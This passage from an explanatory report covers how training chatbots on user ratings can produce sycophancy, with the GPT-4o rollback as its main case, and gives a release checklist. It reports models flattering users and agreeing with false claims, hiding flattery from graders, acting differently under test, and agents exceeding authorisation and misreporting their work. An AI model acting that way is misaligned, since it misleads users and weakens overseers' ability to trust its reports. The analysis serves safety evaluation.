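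**A low weight** on ratings reduces the exponent in the formula. Cutting the weight to a third turns a multiplier of 7.4 into 1.9, so the 20% in the first example would rise to 33% instead of 65%. Meta's test suggests that a lower weight reduces some faults more than others. A weight of 0.1 produced 35% of the gain in hearts seen at 0.3 and 28% of the loss in helpfulness, but 62% of the increase in goodbyes. Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking at the lower weight, yet the habit of saying goodbye was already well established. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had also added thumbs ratings to a mix of other rewards.

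A *helpfulness floor* lets ratings count only for answers that reach a minimum helpfulness score. Suppose a user sends an unclear message. "Bye, sending love!" scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for predicted hearts, while a clarifying question scores 0.8 and 0.1. If the company adds the two scores, the goodbye gets 1.1 and the question gets 0.9. With a floor of 0.6, the goodbye's hearts don't count, so the question scores higher no matter how heavily the company weights hearts.

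Han and colleagues suggest a constraint of this kind but haven't tested it. It would probably have helped, because in their setup each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model didn't score answers to the prompts meant for hearts, so it couldn't lower the score of a pointless goodbye. However, only the ratings matter above a floor, so an answer that barely passes can beat a much more helpful one. The company may therefore want to combine a floor with a weighted sum.

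Meta's training already included a penalty for drift, but the goodbyes increased anyway because the penalty for them was so small. Raising the share of answers with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires an average drift of only about 0.017, as measured by log(π/π₀). With a β of 0.25, that lowers the reward by 0.004 points per answer. The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves overall, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and many bad habits incur only a small penalty.

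Repeated training weakens the penalty further if each version becomes the starting point for the next. If five successive versions each multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.5, the probability of agreement would rise from 20% to 65%, although no single step would look alarming. A company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

Using two reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. The problem with version 12 showed up because one model had learned from public conversations and the other from internal ones. But all five of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favored answers that agreed with mistaken users at least some of the time, so two of them could easily both score a sycophantic answer higher. The second model should learn from people who apply a different standard, such as informed third parties who judge whether an answer is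 correct.

Using ratings only to select training examples, as Meta's social chatbot team does, optimizes for them less strongly than reinforcement learning. It still favours whatever the predictor scores highly, as in the best-of-4 example, and repeating the selection with every version strengthens the effect.

The most cautious choice is to keep ratings out of training and use them to find faults. If one kind of question gets many thumbs-down clicks, people read those conversations, work out what went wrong and write better examples. Nie and colleagues describe a fix like this, though they don't say whether ratings revealed the fault. Their chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. The team collected failures from live traffic, added corrected examples and retrained the reward model, which had given higher scores to English answers. The failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set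 of difficult test cases.

This takes more staff time than training on clicks, and it finds only faults that users notice. It is best suited to factual, medical and personal questions, where a pleasing answer can do harm. For tone and format, where the user's opinion is most of what matters, a company can more safely train on ratings directly, with a low weight and a floor.

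## Deciding whether to release a model that users rate highly

After training a new model, the company has to decide whether to release it to everyone or keep the old one. OpenAI got this decision wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, when user ratings had supported the release. It then published two accounts that together describe what happened in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

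OpenAI develops many small changes to training separately, tests them and combines the successful ones into a single update. The changes for April included the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model then went through these checks:

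| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in use | Some felt it was slightly off, or disliked the change in tone |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
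| A/B test with a small share of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI mostly used its existing tests for hallucination and deception to track progress rather than to block releases.

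OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good numbers and released the model. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this one case can't show how much weight to give a vague doubt.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff monitoring usage and feedback knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

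User feedback therefore helped to expose the problem, although it had also supported the release. OpenAI doesn't explain why the earlier feedback didn't reveal it. Users may have later described the fault in written complaints, which contain detail that is lost in an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI is much more certain about what it did than about why the model became sycophantic:

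| Claim | OpenAI's confidence |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs | Stated as fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | A belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreement | "Likely" |
| Each of the changes played a part | An early assessment that they "may have" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

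The first account, published a few days before the longer one, was simpler. There, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The belief about the main reward is plausible, because changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and two new rewards each score it 1.5 points above. Adding one new reward at a quarter of the total weight still leaves the flattering answer 0.375 points behind. Adding both, at a quarter each, puts it 0.25 points ahead.

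OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward by retraining the model without it, changing nothing else, and comparing how often the two versions agree with false claims. Neither account reports such an experiment. Meta's test with hearts is the closest public substitute, but it didn't measure agreement with false claims.

### Ratings as both target and test

An A/B test can show that a new version causes higher ratings. But OpenAI had trained the new version partly to get higher ratings, so any behavior that received undeserved thumbs-up ratings in training would probably receive them in the test too.

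We can calculate the effect with the invented approval rates from earlier, in which users liked 80% of answers that agreed with an invalid claim and 60% of answers that challenged one. Suppose 10% of conversations contain an invalid claim, and the new version agrees with 60% of these claims, up from 20%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with wrongful agreement | 2% | 6% |
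| Approval where the claim is invalid | 64% | 72% |
| Change in overall approval | – | +0.8 points |

Wrongful agreement has tripled, but the A/B test shows an improvement. With 50,000 ratings for each version, about 80% of them positive, the standard error of the difference is 0.25 percentage points, so the result looks conclusive. A larger test would only make the company more confident that the new version is better. The experiments on flattering advice suggest that adding usage data might not help either.

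Other developers' training signals and release tests overlap too. Cursor reported its A/B results on two of the signals it trains on, kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. The overlap is less dangerous for code, where programmers soon notice many faults, although they may keep an insecure edit for years. Meta's social chatbot team relies less on user signals in training, but it still tests each version on engagement. These tests measure whether the team achieved its aim, but not whether users are better off.

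OpenAI also continued to train part of ChatGPT on user signals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a router that picks which model answers each message. The router learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Measuring correctness should limit the damage on factual questions, but it offers little protection when someone asks who was right in an argument.

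### What an independent test needs

An independent test has to use a standard that an answer can't meet just by pleasing the user, such as whether the user's claim is true. It also needs enough of the relevant cases. In the example above, 400 prompts with invalid claims would easily reveal the problem, because the new version would agree with about 240 of them and the old version with about 80.

The test also has to differ from anything used in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. It then reported these results:

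| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

This may repeat the mistake of April 2025 in a milder form. If the grader misses subtle flattery, training can replace obvious flattery with the subtle kind and still improve the score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, makes this objection. It accepts that subtler sycophancy is an improvement for now, but argues that flattery people don't notice is more dangerous in the long run.

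OpenAI's early A/B tests are somewhat reassuring because they show that the improvement wasn't limited to the fixed prompts. In random samples of real answers, sycophancy was less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader used for these samples was independent of the one used in training, so the results don't fully answer the objection.

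A company could train against one grader and test with another, built by different people from different examples. OpenAI has done something similar for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, and warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Prompts from real traffic are harder to recognise as a test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on conversations resembling ordinary use, with identifying details removed.

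Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. In the study of Claude conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. A company would have to grade about 31,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Only an automated grader could do this at reasonable cost. If it wrongly flagged even 0.1% of harmless conversations, more than half of its flags would be false alarms, so people would have to check them.

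### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let interested users test models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

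The GPT-5 results show that OpenAI kept the promise to measure sycophancy, but the release still had blind spots. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. These tests hadn't existed when OpenAI launched the August version of ChatGPT's default model, so it ran them on that version afterwards:

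| Share of answers within OpenAI's policies | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the scores exaggerate how badly the August version behaved in ordinary use. They still show how a model can improve on the last known problem while nobody measures a related one.

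OpenAI reviewed both test results and live conversations for its May 2026 default model. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that declines on the emotional reliance test were not statistically significant and that undesirable responses didn't increase in online experiments. OpenAI planned to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

A decline that isn't statistically significant can still be serious. Suppose a company tests the old and new versions of a model in 200 conversations each, and safe answers fall from 95% to 91%. Unsafe answers have nearly doubled, but the margin of error is about five points, so the four-point difference isn't significant. It is safer to release the new version only if the test can rule out a decline large enough to matter, which often means running a bigger test.

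In *GPT 5.5*, TheZvi criticises the mental health and reliance measures for a related model because they only record whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy. The criticism is fair, since an answer can follow the policy and still leave someone more dependent on the chatbot.

### When users want the old model back

After the April incident, OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret an answer, as many shoppers did in the hindsight experiment, but it doesn't help when people stay happy with a model that is bad for them, as some GPT-4o users may have done.

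When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and many users protested. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, describes complaints that GPT-4o had been personable and engaging while GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, but retired it in February 2026 despite petitions in which people called it their "best friend" or "a mirror", according to TokenFeed's *GPT-5.5 Instant Now Reads Your Emails, Remembers Everything*.

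By OpenAI's own measure, the version of GPT-4o that users missed was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, even though OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update. In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, Newgas thinks OpenAI could conclude either that sycophancy is frightening and worth avoiding, or that a model's popularity depends heavily on it. The second conclusion would give the company a commercial reason to bring sycophancy back.

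The protests are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Newgas notes that users also got lower usage limits and what seemed to be less capable models. People may have liked GPT-4o's warmth or humour, or been upset to lose something familiar without warning. A blind comparison can separate some of these explanations. Surge AI ran one in which 490 paid evaluators had 850 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, but paid evaluators can't show how users feel when they lose a model after a year of daily use.

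Petitions also come from the people who care most, so they don't show what the average user wants. They still matter because a small group can lose far more than everyone else gains. But the attachment that makes the loss painful may be a sign of the reliance that worries the developer. Neither ratings nor petitions can show whether a particular user is better off with the old model.

The protests are much stronger evidence about how to retire a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people should get at least several months to switch models, unless keeping the old one risks catastrophic harm. That rule would be hard to follow at the current pace of releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the replacement for GPT-5.5 Instant arrived on 6 August 2026, only three months after GPT-5.5 Instant's system card.

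A long notice period also keeps vulnerable users on the old model for longer. The company could reduce this risk by closing the old model to new users immediately and giving existing users time to move. If tests find severe harm, the company should withdraw the model right away and offer support to the people who depend on it.

### A release stopped by alignment tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with less human help. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model had improved on "laziness". But it fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on evaluations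 of both.

Ratings could easily miss these faults. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may give it a thumbs-up when it says it has finished, without checking whether it did what it reported or deleted files it shouldn't have touched. A more persistent model could therefore get higher ratings while being less safe.

The decision shows that poor results on behaviour can now stop a major release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a model just for being too agreeable, because the faults concerned authorisation and honesty in agents, and OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. The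 public reports also don't describe a conflict between high ratings and poor test results, which was the difficulty with GPT-4o.

### A release checklist

A company should write its stop conditions before it sees the A/B results, because good ratings make it tempting to explain away warning signs elsewhere. The numbers below are suggested starting points that each company will have to adjust to its product.

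| Check | How to run it | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by type of use | Compare the new and old versions separately for tasks, factual questions, personal advice and companionship | Most of the gain comes from personal advice or companionship, or ratings for any major use fall by more than 2 points |
| Sycophancy on invalid claims | Use new prompts and a grader kept out of training, with informed third parties checking a sample | The test can't rule out a rise of 5 points in wrongful agreement over the current version or a fixed older one |
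| Vulnerable users | Simulate users who differ in dependence and distress, have clinicians review the answers, and grade a large sample of live conversations | Harmful answers increase for any group, even if the average improves |
| Independent reward models | Compare versions with two models trained on different people's judgments | They disagree about which version is better, or a win rate passes the company's ceiling (Meta uses 65%) |
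| Delayed outcomes | Ask a random sample of A/B users two to four weeks later whether the advice worked | Immediate ratings rise but later ones fall, or more people report regret |
| Expert objections | Collect testers' views in writing before they see the A/B results | An objection has no test yet, or the model fails the test |
| Rollback plan | Keep the old version ready, rehearse the switch and name the person who can order it | Staff can't restore the old version within a day |

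The result of the first check would look suspicious for any companionship app, because most of its ratings concern companionship. A company that makes such an app should give more weight to the checks on vulnerable users and delayed outcomes.

A team can avoid choosing between the testers and the numbers by turning each expert objection into a test. If several testers think a model "feels off", the team can ask them for the answers that bothered them, look for a pattern and write 200 prompts that might trigger it. With GPT-4o, this could have produced a sycophancy test before the release, with a delay of perhaps a few days.

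Some delayed outcomes will appear only after the release, so the company can keep a random 5% of users on the old version for another month and continue the comparison. It should move those users to the new version if it finds the old one is dangerous.

Strict checks will also stop some good models. If each of the seven checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, about 30% of harmless updates will fail at least one. The company should therefore investigate and retest a model that fails, rather than cancel it automatically. But it must count its attempts, because a bad model that fails a test 80% of the time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The company should use new prompts and a larger sample for the retest, and judge the model on all the results together.
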